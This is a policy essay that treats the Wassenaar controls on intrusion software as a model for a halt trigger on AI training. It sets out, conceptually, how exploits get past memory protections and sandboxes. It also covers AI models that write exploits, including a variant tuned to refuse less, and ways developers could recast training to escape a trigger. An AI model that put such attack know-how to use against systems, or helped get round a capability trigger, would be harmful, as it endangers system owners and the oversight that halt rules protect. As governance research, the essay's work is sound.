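# Defining AI cyber capability by function: the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software as a model for a halt trigger

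## The 2013 controls and the idea of a halt trigger

The states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate their export controls on arms and sensitive technology, adopted the term "intrusion software" in December 2013. It covers software that gets past the defences of a computer or phone and then takes or changes data, or alters the way a program runs. The states wanted to restrict the trade in commercial spyware, and they needed wording that would still fit products nobody had built yet, so they defined the software by what it does rather than by who makes it, who buys it or how big it is.

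People who want limits on AI face a similar drafting problem. Some AI models can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. One way to deal with a dangerous ability like this is a halt trigger, which is a condition agreed in advance. If a model meets the condition, its training stops until stated requirements are satisfied. The Wassenaar states have already drafted a similar condition for ordinary software, and have spent the years since finding out what their wording covers.

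### How the Arrangement works

The Wassenaar Arrangement is named after the suburb of The Hague where governments agreed in 1995 on a successor to COCOM, the Cold War export control regime. It has operated since 1996. Its *About Us* page lists 42 participating states, including the United States, Japan, India, Russia, Ukraine and most of the EU. China and Israel are not members. Korzak (2025), in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, counts that as one of the built-in limits of the controls, since Israel has a thriving technology industry.

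The members maintain two lists, one for munitions and one for "dual-use" goods and technologies, which have both civil and military uses. A plenary, normally held each December, adopts changes by consensus, so the United States and Russia must both accept the wording. The deliberations are confidential, and in 2013 outsiders had to ask the negotiators afterwards what they had meant.

An entry has no legal force until a state puts it into its own law, and each state decides whether to allow a particular transfer. The EU's dual-use regulation makes the Wassenaar standards directly applicable law in every member state, according to SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute. Britain publishes its own list. The United States adopted the 2013 entries only in 2021, in amended form, after a domestic dispute over the wording.

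Once an item is listed, an exporter may need a licence to send it abroad, but the item is not banned. For software, "sending" can mean an email or a download. The Arrangement covers only transfers, and Korzak points out that its members do not control the development, production, possession or use of what they list. A company can write spyware, store it and sell it to its own country's police, and no Wassenaar rule applies until the product goes abroad.

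The 2013 controls apply when an item is exported, whereas a halt trigger for AI would apply during training, which is part of development. The controls can therefore serve as a model for defining the trigger, but not for the legal mechanism that enforces it.

### Why states acted in 2013

After the Arab Spring of 2011, reporters and campaigners found Western surveillance products in the hands of governments accused of serious human rights violations. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025) traces the debate back to those reports. Korzak names three of the companies involved: Gamma International, Amesys and Hacking Team. A two-year campaign for export restrictions followed, and the December 2013 Wassenaar plenary adopted two additions to the dual-use list.

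France proposed a control on systems that monitor traffic across whole networks, which states accepted with little argument. Britain's proposal led to the control on "intrusion software". Its original title, according to Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology*, was "Advanced Persistent Threat Software and related equipment (offensive cyber tools)". Privacy International, a campaign group that had pushed for the controls, thought the final term echoed spyware marketing. The spyware product FinFisher used the slogan "offensive IT intrusion", and its sellers claimed that it got past 40 regularly tested antivirus systems.

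Human rights were only part of the motive for the controls. The free-expression network IFEX relayed a Financial Times report from the week of the plenary that Western intelligence agencies feared other states would use network inspection systems for espionage or to thwart cyber attacks. In a 2017 Wassenaar Arrangement briefing, *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016*, the British official John King listed attacks by criminal organisations and by states among the concerns behind the intrusion entries. The US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, cited surveillance, espionage and the disruption of networks as its reasons in a later rule (BIS, 2022).

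The governments had several harms in mind and did not all rank them the same way. None of those harms appears in the definition. This is one attraction of defining by function, because states that disagree about why a thing is dangerous can still agree on what it does.

### An attack, step by step

Suppose a security agency wants to read the messages on a journalist's laptop, and the laptop's document viewer has a flaw. When a file contains a font name longer than the programmers expected, the viewer copies it past the end of the memory reserved for it and overwrites the record of which instruction to run next. A flaw that someone can use to make a system do what its owner did not allow is called a vulnerability. The agency's supplier builds a file with an overlong font name that makes the viewer run instructions the supplier chose. That file is an exploit, which is code or input that makes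 use of a vulnerability. If the people who could fix the viewer do not know about the flaw, it is a zero-day, and an exploit that relies on it is also called a zero-day.

On a modern laptop the overlong name alone would probably achieve nothing, because the system has protective countermeasures, which are techniques meant to keep code running safely. Three come up throughout the Wassenaar debate. Data execution prevention stops the processor from running instructions stored in memory reserved for data, so the supplier cannot just put its own program inside the document. Address space layout randomisation loads the viewer's components at unpredictable places in memory, so the supplier does not know which address to redirect the viewer to. A sandbox limits which parts of the system the viewer can access, so even a hijacked viewer cannot open the journalist's messages.

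A working exploit has to get past all three. It might first make the viewer leak one of its memory addresses, which reveals the layout. It can then chain together snippets of the viewer's own code, which the processor will run because they are already code, and finally use another flaw to escape the sandbox. After that it installs spyware, which hides from the antivirus, copies the messages and sends them to a server from which an operator issues further commands.

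King's slides break an attack down in much the same way. The attacker generates the malicious code offline, goes online to deliver it, hides it on the machine while everything looks normal, and then carries out the plan.

### The definition, clause by clause

The UK government's *Dual-Use List* (2025) has the wording in force in December 2025. The core of the definition matches the 2013 text except for a hyphen. Stripped down, it has this shape:

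*(avoids detection OR defeats protection) AND (takes or changes data OR alters how a program runs)*

The definition of intrusion software covers only software "specially designed or modified" to get past defences. The phrase is common in export control law, and it excludes software that merely happens to be useful for that purpose. Most countries have no settled meaning for "specially designed", and the phrase will be hard to apply to AI models, which developers train for a wide range of tasks at once.

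Software meets the first condition if it avoids detection by "monitoring tools", which include antivirus products, firewalls and intrusion detection systems, or if it defeats "protective countermeasures". The list gives the three techniques on the journalist's laptop only as examples of countermeasures, so a protection invented later would also count. The defences must belong to a computer or "network-capable device", which includes mobile devices and smart meters, according to a note.

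After getting past a defence, the software must also do one of two things. One is to extract data, or to modify system or user data. The other is to modify the "standard execution path" of a program, meaning the order in which the program normally runs its instructions, so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

The attack on the journalist contains two pieces of intrusion software. The exploit qualifies because it defeats protections and alters the viewer's execution path, and the spyware qualifies because it avoids detection and extracts data. An ordinary backup program copies every file on the machine, but it doesn't qualify because it neither avoids detection nor defeats protections. A program that evades the antivirus scanner and then sits idle doesn't qualify either.

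The definition applies regardless of the owner's consent or the software's novelty, and it sets no minimum level of sophistication. Software used by a tester whom a bank has hired to break into its systems may fit the definition as well as a thief's does. An old exploit for a flaw that everyone patched years ago counts as much as a zero-day, as long as it defeats a countermeasure.

A definition this wide needed exceptions from the start, and three groups of software are excluded by name:

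- Hypervisors, debuggers and software reverse engineering tools. A hypervisor runs other operating systems inside itself. A debugger lets a programmer stop a running program and inspect it, and reverse engineering tools help people work out how a program functions without its source code.
- Digital rights management software, which enforces copyright restrictions on the user's own device.
- Software that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover assets, such as a program that reports the location of a stolen laptop.

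Debuggers show why the drafters included exceptions. Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items" Put Security…*, observe that a debugger works by inserting breakpoints that divert control of the program under inspection, which is very close to what the execution-path clause describes. They also note that the definition describes operations while the exceptions name whole products, so a debugger component shipped separately might not count as a debugger.

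### Two layers

It would be natural to assume that the Wassenaar states control intrusion software. They don't. Having defined it, they left it off the list, and put the controls on the things around it. There are three main entries, all in Category 4 of the dual-use list, which deals with computers:

- 4.A.5 covers systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified for the generation, command and control, or delivery of intrusion software.
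- 4.D.4 covers software specially designed or modified for the same three activities.
- 4.E.1.c covers technology for the development of intrusion software. "Technology" here means the specific information that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item.

A 2017 amendment introduced the phrase "command and control", replacing the original entries' looser references to "operation" of intrusion software and "communication with" it. Other entries cover software for developing the controlled tools and the technology for making or using them.

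In the journalist's case, the controls cover the supplier's program for producing customised copies of the spyware, the system that delivers them, and the console from which the operator gives orders. They do not cover the spyware on the laptop or the exploit that let it in. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirms in its guidance for exporters, *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), that an unpublished, working exploit falls outside the entries. If a program runs on the victim's machine and delivers further intrusion software from there, BIS treats it as intrusion software too, which leaves it uncontrolled.

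Under the technology entry, unpublished know-how for writing an exploit can be controlled, even though these entries do not require a company to get a licence to export a finished exploit.

People close to the negotiations have given two reasons for not controlling intrusion software itself. Technical and government experts involved in the drafting told Privacy International that a control on malware would have hindered researchers and antivirus companies, who constantly send each other samples (*Export controls and the implications for security research tools*). King's slides add that each instance of intrusion software is different, and that if the software itself were controlled, anyone who travelled abroad with an infected computer could be violating export controls.

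Experts who took part in the negotiations told the law and policy site Just Security that they meant to curb trade in the systems that spread and operate intrusion software, such as FinFisher, but not in the exploits and rootkits (software that hides an intruder's presence on a machine) that security researchers use. Just Security accepted that this was the intent but doubted that the wording achieved it. Bratus and colleagues argued that no clear boundary separates a program from the tools that generate it.

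King's own examples suggest that the line is hard to hold. He listed malware samples, reports to bug bounty programmes (which pay outsiders for finding vulnerabilities) and open source penetration testing software as not controlled. He listed as controlled both penetration testing software, whose purpose he gave as testing how robust an organisation's protection is, and a commercial malware toolkit for law enforcement. The toolkit was the intended target, but the penetration testing software is a defender's tool that was controlled because it performs the same function.

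### From a licence to a halt

A halt trigger, like an export control entry, needs wording that two parties will apply in the same way even when one of them would rather not. But a halt trigger is much less selective in its effects. If an export office classifies a product too broadly, the exporter applies for a licence and loses some weeks or a sale. If a halt trigger is too broad, training stops on a general-purpose model, built for uses such as translation, medicine and programming, because of one ability among thousands. If the trigger is too narrow, the developer goes ahead with training that should have been halted.

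Function is one of several things a drafter could build the condition on. Most of the alternatives already have examples in the control lists.

| Defined by | Example | A halt trigger of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Intrusion software | The model can write code that defeats a device's protections and takes control of a program on it |
| Purpose | "Vaccine": a licensed or trial product intended to stimulate a protective immune response | The developer is training the model to carry out attacks |
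| Effect | No close match among the cyber entries; "software that disrupts a network" would be one | The model could cause a regional blackout |
| Numerical parameter | "Missiles": systems able to carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km | The training run has used more than a set amount of computation |
| Named list | "Materials resistant to corrosion by UF6": copper, stainless steel, aluminium and others | The model has solved any task on a published list |

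A test based on purpose works tolerably well in export control because there is a customer whose intended use can be considered. An American exporter loses one of the main licence exceptions for cyber tools if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tools on a system without the owner's authorisation. During training there is no customer yet, and the developer's purpose is to make a generally capable model, which doesn't help decide whether to halt.

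A trigger based on a tool's effects is appealing because the effects are what people fear. But they depend as much on the victim's defences and the attacker's resources as on the tool. Someone would have to forecast them in advance, and a developer with billions of dollars at stake can always produce a more reassuring forecast.

Numerical thresholds are easy to check. The dual-use list controls digital computers above 70 "weighted teraflops", a measure of calculating speed, and an engineer can work out whether a machine exceeds that limit. But a threshold is only a proxy for what worries people, and it becomes outdated as technology advances. Lists of named items leave even less doubt about what is covered, but they miss anything nobody thought to include.

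A definition can also combine these kinds. The Wassenaar entry for drones used to rest on function alone, covering aircraft that could fly themselves or that a pilot could fly from beyond visual range. According to the 2017 briefing, this did not clearly distinguish commercial drones from the ones that worried governments. The states kept the function and added figures for flight endurance and wind resistance. The intrusion software definition has a function and a short list of named exceptions, but no such figures. A halt trigger may well need a function, figures and named exceptions.

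In 2013, the Wassenaar states described intrusion software by its function. The question is whether a trigger for halting an AI model's training can describe a cyber capability the same way without also halting models that have only the skills of a good defender or general-purpose programmer.

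## Describing the function

To write a halt trigger based on cyber capability, a drafter must first describe what the dangerous software does. The Wassenaar definition of intrusion software is written in technical terms and doesn't refer to anyone's motives, so a drafter could adapt it by putting "the model can write" in front of it. But computer scientists have criticised its wording since 2014, and several of their objections apply more strongly to a halt trigger than to an export licence.

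### The standard execution path

The clause that covers exploits refers to modifying the "standard execution path" of a program so that the program runs instructions supplied from outside. The phrase seems to describe a physical property, as if every program had one normal route through its instructions and an exploit diverted the program from it.

The Wassenaar definition of intrusion software refers to modifying a program's "standard execution path", but ordinary software has no single such path. In October 2014 Bratus and colleagues gave the example of the Firefox browser, whose official site then offered more than ten thousand add-ons, each of which adds outside instructions to the browser's own. The Apache web server, which then ran roughly 40% of websites, came with a similar mechanism. If "standard" means the path a program takes as its maker shipped it, installing an add-on modifies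 that path. Bratus and colleagues therefore read "standard" as "expected by developers".

Bratus (2015) built a full argument on that reading in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*. The states wanted to describe a technology by its intrinsic features, so that nobody would have to judge intentions. This fails because an engineer can't read the standard path off the code, which contains every path that any input can trigger, including the one an attacker uses. When the document viewer on the journalist's laptop copies an overlong font name past the end of its reserved memory, it is executing its instructions exactly as written, and that path is non-standard only because the programmers didn't intend it.

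Bratus also rejects defining "standard" as the path a program takes most of the time. Programs have to handle rare conditions correctly, and they carry old, rarely used features for compatibility. He cites Shellshock, a flaw discovered in 2014 in Bash, the program that interprets commands on many servers. Attackers abused a little-known feature, and its developers could say only in hindsight, more than 20 years later, that they had not meant it to work that way.

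That leaves the specification, which describes how the software ought to behave and so records what people intended. No general method can recover it from the code. Whole research fields work on expressing programmers' intentions precisely, and according to Bratus, engineers can automatically check only a handful of practical programs against those intentions. If there were a reliable test for abnormal execution, finding vulnerabilities would be easy and nobody would need the export control. So the clause in effect covers software that makes a program do what its programmers did not intend. The definition again depends on intent, now that of a third party, the maker of the attacked program, who can announce it after the event.

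In clear cases this is less of a problem than Bratus suggests. No software company would claim that it meant for font names to be able to take control of its viewer, and courts often have to decide what a designer intended. An export official with a few weeks to review one product could make that judgment.

A functional definition is hardest to apply to the most advanced attacks. Bratus quotes Aaron Adams of the security firm NCC Group, who saw exploitation techniques moving towards "the boundary between bug and expected behavior". At that boundary, the system runs as designed and the attacker still gets what he wants. The strongest models, which a halt trigger is meant for, are also the most likely to find such attacks. A developer that wanted to keep training could then argue, with some reason, that its model had only used a feature.

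### Ordinary programs that do the same thing

The term "modification" is also a problem because it covers ordinary software. Debuggers modify the execution of other programs, as do linkers, which connect a program to shared code when it starts, and the parts of an operating system that handle errors. Every security patch also modifies execution, since it consists of instructions from outside.

Bratus and colleagues' most developed example is Detours, a code library from Microsoft. Suppose the company behind the journalist's document viewer has closed, and her employer wants to fix the font flaw itself. Detours can rewrite one of the viewer's functions in memory. It replaces the first few instructions with a jump to the employer's own function, which checks the length of the font name, rejects anything too long and passes the rest to the original function. Programmers call this hooking, and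 they also use it to tune performance and to upgrade old software that never had an update mechanism, including software that runs physical infrastructure.

An attacker can use the same library to hook the same function and insert code that copies every document the viewer opens. *Practical Malware Analysis*, a textbook that Bratus and colleagues quote, describes malware authors as fond of Detours. They mostly use it to attach their own code to programs already on the disk.

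Altering the execution path does not by itself make a program intrusion software. The program must also be specially designed or modified to avoid monitoring tools or to defeat protective countermeasures. Microsoft built Detours for neither purpose, so Bratus and colleagues go too far in concluding that it is intrusion software. The case against the wording therefore depends on how broadly one reads "defeat".

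The Wassenaar wording on defeating protective countermeasures can also cover ordinary maintenance software. Operators of servers that must run day and night patch them without stopping them, which engineers call hot-patching. The patching program must first find the function it will replace, which address space layout randomisation has put at an unpredictable address. To do this, it searches memory for the function's pattern of bytes. An exploit has to find the same address. Bratus and colleagues expect that a reasonable judge who knew the technology would say the patching program had defeated the randomisation. Forensic investigators also scan memory this way.

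A careful drafter could still separate the patching program from the exploit by how much access each starts with. The patching program runs with the administrator's permission and can already read the memory it scans, whereas randomisation is meant to stop somebody who can't. The exploit starts with only a file that the victim opens. Starting access is a technical fact, but the Wassenaar wording leaves it out.

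Jailbreaking is harder to separate from spyware. People jailbreak their own phones to install software that the manufacturer doesn't allow. Developers once delivered an iPhone jailbreak through a web page. When the owner visited the page, an exploit took over the browser, and the jailbreak then removed the phone's restrictions. Spyware delivered through a web page also starts from outside, gets past the sandbox and runs foreign instructions. The only difference is whether the owner wants this to happen, which no description of function can capture.

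Covering phone jailbreaks is a real drawback for an export control, since hobbyists may end up needing licences, but it is hardly one for a halt trigger. A model that can write a jailbreak for a fully updated phone can also write the code that phone spyware uses to break in, so the trigger ought to include jailbreaks.

The demonstration exploits that security researchers write raise the same issue. A researcher living in Switzerland complained in *Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security* that proving a flaw is real means building something reliable enough to be dangerous. Such a demonstration fits the definition if it defeats address randomisation and runs its own code. That is a good reason not to require a licence from the researcher, but the same skill in a model should not be ignored.

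### Exceptions written for products

The exception for debuggers covers the finished product but may not cover its parts. Bratus and colleagues think that even a judge who had used debuggers might not call the module that inserts breakpoints a debugger if it were released without a user interface. Yet programmers make most of their progress in modules like this one, and Detours is such a module.

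A list of exempted products also dates quickly. BlackIce, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by hooking into the operating system at a time when Microsoft offered nothing comparable. The exceptions do not include firewalls, so anyone who invents the equivalent for a new kind of device must rely on officials reading "defeat" narrowly.

In *Rethinking Intrusion Software*, a Microsoft paper, Goodwin, Griffin and colleagues (2016) called the definition "fatally overbroad" and tabulated the defensive work it might cover. One example is shims, small pieces of code that redirect an old application so that it runs on a new operating system. Another is the sandboxes in which security companies run suspicious files. Malware often checks for a sandbox and hides its malicious behavior if it finds one, so the sandbox has to conceal its own monitoring, much as a rootkit conceals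 an intruder. Goodwin and colleagues expected any list of exceptions to become unmanageable and outdated.

Exceptions of this type fail in a more basic way for an AI model, which can write software components but is not itself a debugger or a hypervisor. An exception for "the ability to write debuggers" would cover the ability to write code that seizes control of a running program, and that code also works inside malware.

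### The reply that breadth did no harm

The negotiators replied to the complaint about breadth that an overly broad definition didn't matter, because intrusion software itself was not on the control list. After talking to them, Privacy International explained that zero-day exploits and jailbreaking software would remain uncontrolled.

*Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, Anderson's 2015 study for the digital rights group Access, gives the most detailed defense of the controls, product by product. He argues that BlackIce and antivirus products are not intrusion software, and that the exception for debuggers covers the reverse engineering tool IDA Pro and fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input to see what breaks.

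But to clear two hard cases, the penetration testing toolkit Metasploit and jailbreaking software, he relied on a rule outside the definition. The General Software Note in the control lists exempts software that anybody can get and can install without much help from the supplier. Anderson also admitted that the definition bears "more than a passing resemblance" to normal security work.

The reply mostly holds as a defence of an export control. Just Security asked whether the controlled item might turn out to be a single line of code that installs a rootkit, but the two-layer structure kept finished exploits off the list.

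A halt trigger has no second layer unless someone writes one. If the condition is "the model can write intrusion software", a definition written to have no direct legal effect becomes the whole rule. A model would meet it by writing an exploit for a long-patched flaw using a textbook method of bypassing address randomisation, which is coursework for security students. The trigger also has no counterpart to the General Software Note, which exempts Metasploit from the export rules because it is publicly available. The public availability of a similar tool doesn't remove a model's ability.

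### Attacks that the definition misses

Negotiators and critics argued mainly about what the definition wrongly includes. In *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) give firewalls and antivirus products as examples, since the definition lists them as "monitoring tools" and they themselves extract data from networks and computers. Ruohonen and Kimppa also found it unclear whether the definition covers forensics and debugging tools. The firewall example is weak for the same reason as the Detours example, since an ordinary firewall neither hides from monitoring nor defeats a protection.

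Their point about omissions is stronger. The execution-path clause seems aimed at buffer overflows, like the attack on the journalist's viewer. But many attacks never bring in outside instructions. Some exploit logic errors, such as a website that shows a customer someone else's account when he changes a number in the web address.

Ruohonen and Kimppa use SQL injection as their test case. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website carelessly pastes visitors' input into its queries, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can retrieve every customer's record. It is unclear whether that fragment is an "externally provided instruction", because the site routinely runs text from visitors, and Ruohonen and Kimppa see no way to separate the injected commands from the rest.

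The data-extraction clause doesn't reliably fill this gap. It applies only if the software also evades monitoring or defeats a protective countermeasure. An unguarded website may have nothing to evade, and attacking it involves none of the three countermeasures the list names. An attacker could steal a bank's customer database using software the definition doesn't cover. Ruohonen and Kimppa thought the kind of flaw the clause describes was probably becoming rarer, thanks to better protections and safer programming languages, while web vulnerabilities multiplied. A halt trigger with this wording could miss a model that excelled at the most common kinds of break-in.

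### What the critics would have written instead

Bratus and colleagues wanted to control "exfiltration software" instead of intrusion software, because they reasoned that surveillance requires somebody to receive the data. Their definition covers software designed to transmit data that it did not create, except where the data's creator, or a user or administrator of the system, has given informed permission. A further clause covers software that sends data out of a network without direction from anybody in charge of the network. They checked the wording against online shops, advertising, phone apps and whistleblowers, and found that it would not restrict any of them.

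This is a clear improvement as a control on spyware, because it no longer covers hot-patching, fuzzing and jailbreaking. But it also excludes ransomware that locks files without sending them anywhere and software that simply destroys data. It would not cover the sabotage carried out by Stuxnet, the malware built to disrupt Iran's uranium enrichment, because the harm was to machinery. Bratus and colleagues also accepted that the wording misses spyware that stores the data it collects on the device for somebody to retrieve in person, but they considered such spyware impractical.

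The idea works badly as a halt trigger. Any competent programmer can write code that copies a folder to a distant server, so the definition depends almost entirely on permission. It leaves out the difficult part, which is getting in. Its exception for data that the system provides "as part of routine and expected behavior" depends on somebody's expectations as much as the standard execution path does.

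In *Cyber Weapons and Export Control*, Herr and Rosenzweig (2015) divided malware into three components: a propagation method that carries the code to its target, exploits that let it in and allow it to run, and a payload that does the harm. They counted something as a weapon only if it had all three and the payload could cause destructive digital or physical effects. They regarded exploits on their own as inherently dual-use.

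Stuxnet is the model case of a cyber weapon defined by function. It used previously unknown flaws to spread over local networks and on USB sticks, and its payload targeted the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges. Such a definition can classify a tool before anyone has used it, unlike a definition based on actual use. But it would not count the spyware that prompted the 2013 controls as a weapon, because a payload that quietly reads messages destroys nothing.

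Goodwin and colleagues proposed controlling "intrusion delivery platforms", meaning software that exploits a process to obtain access, evades analysis or protection, and enables either unauthorised access or the destruction of a system. Software would have to meet all three conditions, which excludes most defensive tools. One way to meet the access condition is to use a flaw for which no fix is widely available. The Wassenaar definition has no such measure of difficulty.

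The exceptions undo much of the gain. One exempts sales under $1 million, on the theory that big government deals cost more. But Anderson's study puts the price of FinFisher at €1,170 or more per targeted device, so licences for 500 targets could cost as little as €585,000. Another exempts capabilities developed to add to or modify the functionality of systems, which the developer of a general-purpose model could say of nearly everything it trains.

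Other critics did not try to change the description of the function and proposed narrowing other parts of the rule. Anderson (2015), in *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce*, a joint submission with Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others, asked that the technology entry apply only to transfers to governments or for military or police purposes. That limit would not work for a model in training, which has no customer to examine. Mulbry, in a law review note, preferred that treaties list the controlled software more specifically.

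Lin and Trachtman (2018), in *Using International Export Controls to Bolster Cyber Defenses*, doubted that any simple category would be enough and expected governments and industry to keep adjusting the wording. They were sceptical of controlling only complete platforms, because someone could export easily assembled components separately. But export controls don't normally restrict a truck tyre just because it would fit a mobile missile launcher. Lin and Trachtman suggested asking whether a component is critical to the platform and hard to replace. An exploit for an unpatched flaw in a well-defended system usually meets both tests, while code that deletes or copies files meets neither. This is a good reason to base a halt trigger on the break-in rather than the payload.

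Ruohonen and Kimppa recommended using terms that computer scientists and the security industry have already settled. Security engineers describe break-ins in terms of who has permission to do what, so a drafter might describe the function like this: *starting with no more access than an outsider has, the model's code gains the ability to run programs, or to read or change data, that the system's access rules reserve for someone else.* This description still depends on intent, but it is the intent of the people who run the system, who can write it down before anyone tests the model.

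This wording excludes the hot-patching program, the debugger and the employer's Detours fix, because whoever runs them already has the access they use. It covers SQL injection and a jailbreak delivered through a web page. Attacks that work by deception are harder to classify. FinFisher's sellers offered a product that imitated YouTube and invited the victim to install a fake update. Because the victim installs the spyware with her own permissions, the code may never have to break an access rule, and a drafter who wanted to cover such attacks would need a separate clause.

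## Choosing what the definition applies to

A drafter who has described the break-in must still decide whether the description applies to a single exploit, a tool that makes exploits, the knowledge behind them, or an AI model that can write exploits but also translate contracts and debug payroll software. In 2013, the Wassenaar states controlled the tools and the knowledge but did not control the exploits themselves, and they had no reason to consider AI models.

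### Built for the job

For tools, the phrase "specially designed or modified" connects an item to its function. An email program can carry an infected document to a journalist, but nobody designed it for that, so it is not controlled.

The US Commerce Department's guidance illustrates the phrase with examples but doesn't define it. Under the guidance, a penetration testing tool falls under the entries if its makers designed or modified it to launch exploits or other malware that meets the definition of intrusion software. The entries don't cover port scanners, which list the services a machine offers to the network, or packet sniffers, which record network traffic. They also don't cover vulnerability scanners that find flaws without exploiting them. A commercial tool built to deliver jailbreaks to phones can require a licence, even though the phone's owner wants the result. The phrase therefore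 concerns the immediate job the designer built the tool to do, and a benign larger purpose doesn't exempt the tool.

An item with several functions can be classified under a different heading. Commercial penetration testing software often also encrypts data or cracks passwords, and BIS still classifies such software as an encryption product. If the manufacturer removes the encryption, the intrusion entries may apply instead.

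Since the entries leave out exploits, BIS says it would not ask an exporter for the technical details of a zero-day. Published software and technology fall outside the American rules, and so does remote use. A tester who runs penetration software on a server in the United States against a client's network overseas has not exported the software, but may need a licence if he first downloads it onto the client's network.

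### Research tools that write exploits

The entries cover tools for the "generation" of intrusion software. Bratus and colleagues objected in 2014 that this wording applied directly to two kinds of research tool.

One was automatic exploit generation. An engine searches a program for a path on which it can be exploited, then produces an input that leads there and lets an attacker control the program. The technique's inventors adapted it from software verification, where a tool checks that a program obeys a rule for safe behaviour. Given the journalist's document viewer, the engine might find the font-name flaw and produce a file that exploits it.

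The researchers wanted to help programmers, who usually have more bugs than they can fix and can't easily tell which are dangerous. A working exploit shows that a bug is dangerous.

The other case was the return-oriented-programming compiler. Return-oriented programming means chaining together snippets of a program's own code, as in the attack on the journalist's laptop. Finding suitable snippets by hand is slow, so the compiler searches the target for them and strings them together to do whatever its user specifies. Offensive researchers had known the technique since at least 1999 or 2000, and academics published on it in 2007 and 2008, but the early defences did not account for an automated search. Bratus and colleagues argue that software vendors saw the threat clearly only after somebody built working compilers, which also gave defenders something to test their protections against.

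The phrase "specially designed" excludes neither tool from the controls, because both were designed to generate exploits. The American rule on published software exempts a university group that releases its engine. But Bratus and colleagues expected the engines to move from academic prototypes to startups, which have the staff to make them work on real software. A startup that keeps its code private and wants to sell abroad loses the exemption just as the research becomes useful to defenders.

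Bratus and colleagues also argued more broadly that programmers keep moving work out of individual programs and into libraries, compilers and other tools that generate the code for them. Exploits went the same way, from code written by hand for one occasion to the output of specialised compilers. A rule that exempts exploits but covers the tools that generate them will therefore apply to more and more of the field as it matures.

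Language models take the process a step further, because a user can now instruct the tool with a sentence of English. But a language model that writes exploits also has many other uses, so restricting it would affect more than restricting an exploit engine, which only writes exploits.

### A general-purpose model under the export entries

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it initially gave only to selected industry partners and open source developers. Its researchers reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Engineers with no security training asked it in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely and had a complete exploit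 the next morning. Given flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced only two in several hundred attempts.

Mythos Preview clearly generates intrusion software, but whether it is "specially designed" to do so depends on how Anthropic made it. Carlini and colleagues write that the company did not explicitly train it for these skills, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy," and that the same improvements made it better at patching. If so, the model resembles an ordinary compiler, which compiles an attacker's source code as well as everyone else's, and it probably does not meet the "specially designed" test.

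The other Wassenaar-style entries wouldn't cover the model either. The exploits it writes are not controlled. If it runs on a server in the United States and a customer abroad sends it requests, the guidance on remote penetration testing suggests that nobody has exported the model. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it counts as published software. The entry for knowledge doesn't contain the phrase "specially designed" and could cover a detailed private explanation of how to build a particular exploit, but it would be a stretch to call a whole model information for developing intrusion software. A company that sent an unpublished model to a foreign buyer would still be exporting it, but the controls would apply only if the model fit one of the entries.

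*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog essay, questions Anthropic's account of where the skill came from. It suggests that Mythos was probably the first model whose developer seriously trained it to invent and defend against cyberattacks through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its developer adjusts it according to how well it did. The suspicion is reasonable because a computer can check automatically whether an attack worked, which makes exploits well suited to this method. Carlini and colleagues chose to look for memory errors partly because software can verify them reliably. But the essay has no direct evidence, and Anthropic's denial is fairly flat. The word "explicitly" in that denial does leave some room, since ordinary programming exercises may include plenty of work on security bugs.

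Outsiders can't tell whether a model was "specially designed" for a purpose, which is a serious problem for a trigger that uses that term. Two models with identical abilities could be classified differently depending on training that only the developer can see. The developer could also change the classification by describing the exploit exercises as debugging practice.

### A variant tuned for cyber work

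The words "or modified" matter more for AI than the rest of the phrase. Developers now train finished general models further for security work, and the resulting variants come close to the 2013 idea of a tool.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber in August. OpenAI built it on its general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and trained it to refuse less and to perform better at specialised tasks such as finding zero-days and developing exploit chains. Approved customers use it for authorised research and testing. An export official could easily conclude that OpenAI modified this model for the generation of intrusion software, since the company describes the training in nearly those terms.

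OpenAI's own tests suggest that the further training changed the model's willingness much more than its skill:

- On requests for advanced attack work, such as exploit chains and ways around authentication, GPT-5.6-Cyber complied 95.0% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol complied 1.5% of the time, or 2.0% for approved defenders who use it without the outer layer of safeguards.
- GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, and on an internal test of finding new flaws and judging how severe they are.
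- It did worse than Sol on an internal test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI puts down to shorter, less detailed reports.
- On ExploitBench, a harder test in which more of the target's protections stay switched on, Sol did best under the standard limit of 300 turns. The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600.

OpenAI placed both models in the same band of its safety framework, "High" for cyber capability and below "Critical".

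A trigger that used the phrase "specially designed or modified" would stop work on GPT-5.6-Cyber and let GPT-5.6 Sol continue, although Sol is about as good at writing exploits and better on one of the hardest tests. This might be tolerable for an export licence, because a tool that readily complies is more useful to a buyer than one that refuses. It makes little sense for a halt, because further training can reduce refusals, as OpenAI showed, and Sol already had the underlying ability.

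### "Capable of"

The obvious replacement is a definition based on what the model can do, whatever it was designed for. The control lists already define "missiles" this way. The term covers systems that can carry a certain load a certain distance, regardless of what their builders intended, so a rocket built to launch satellites can qualify.

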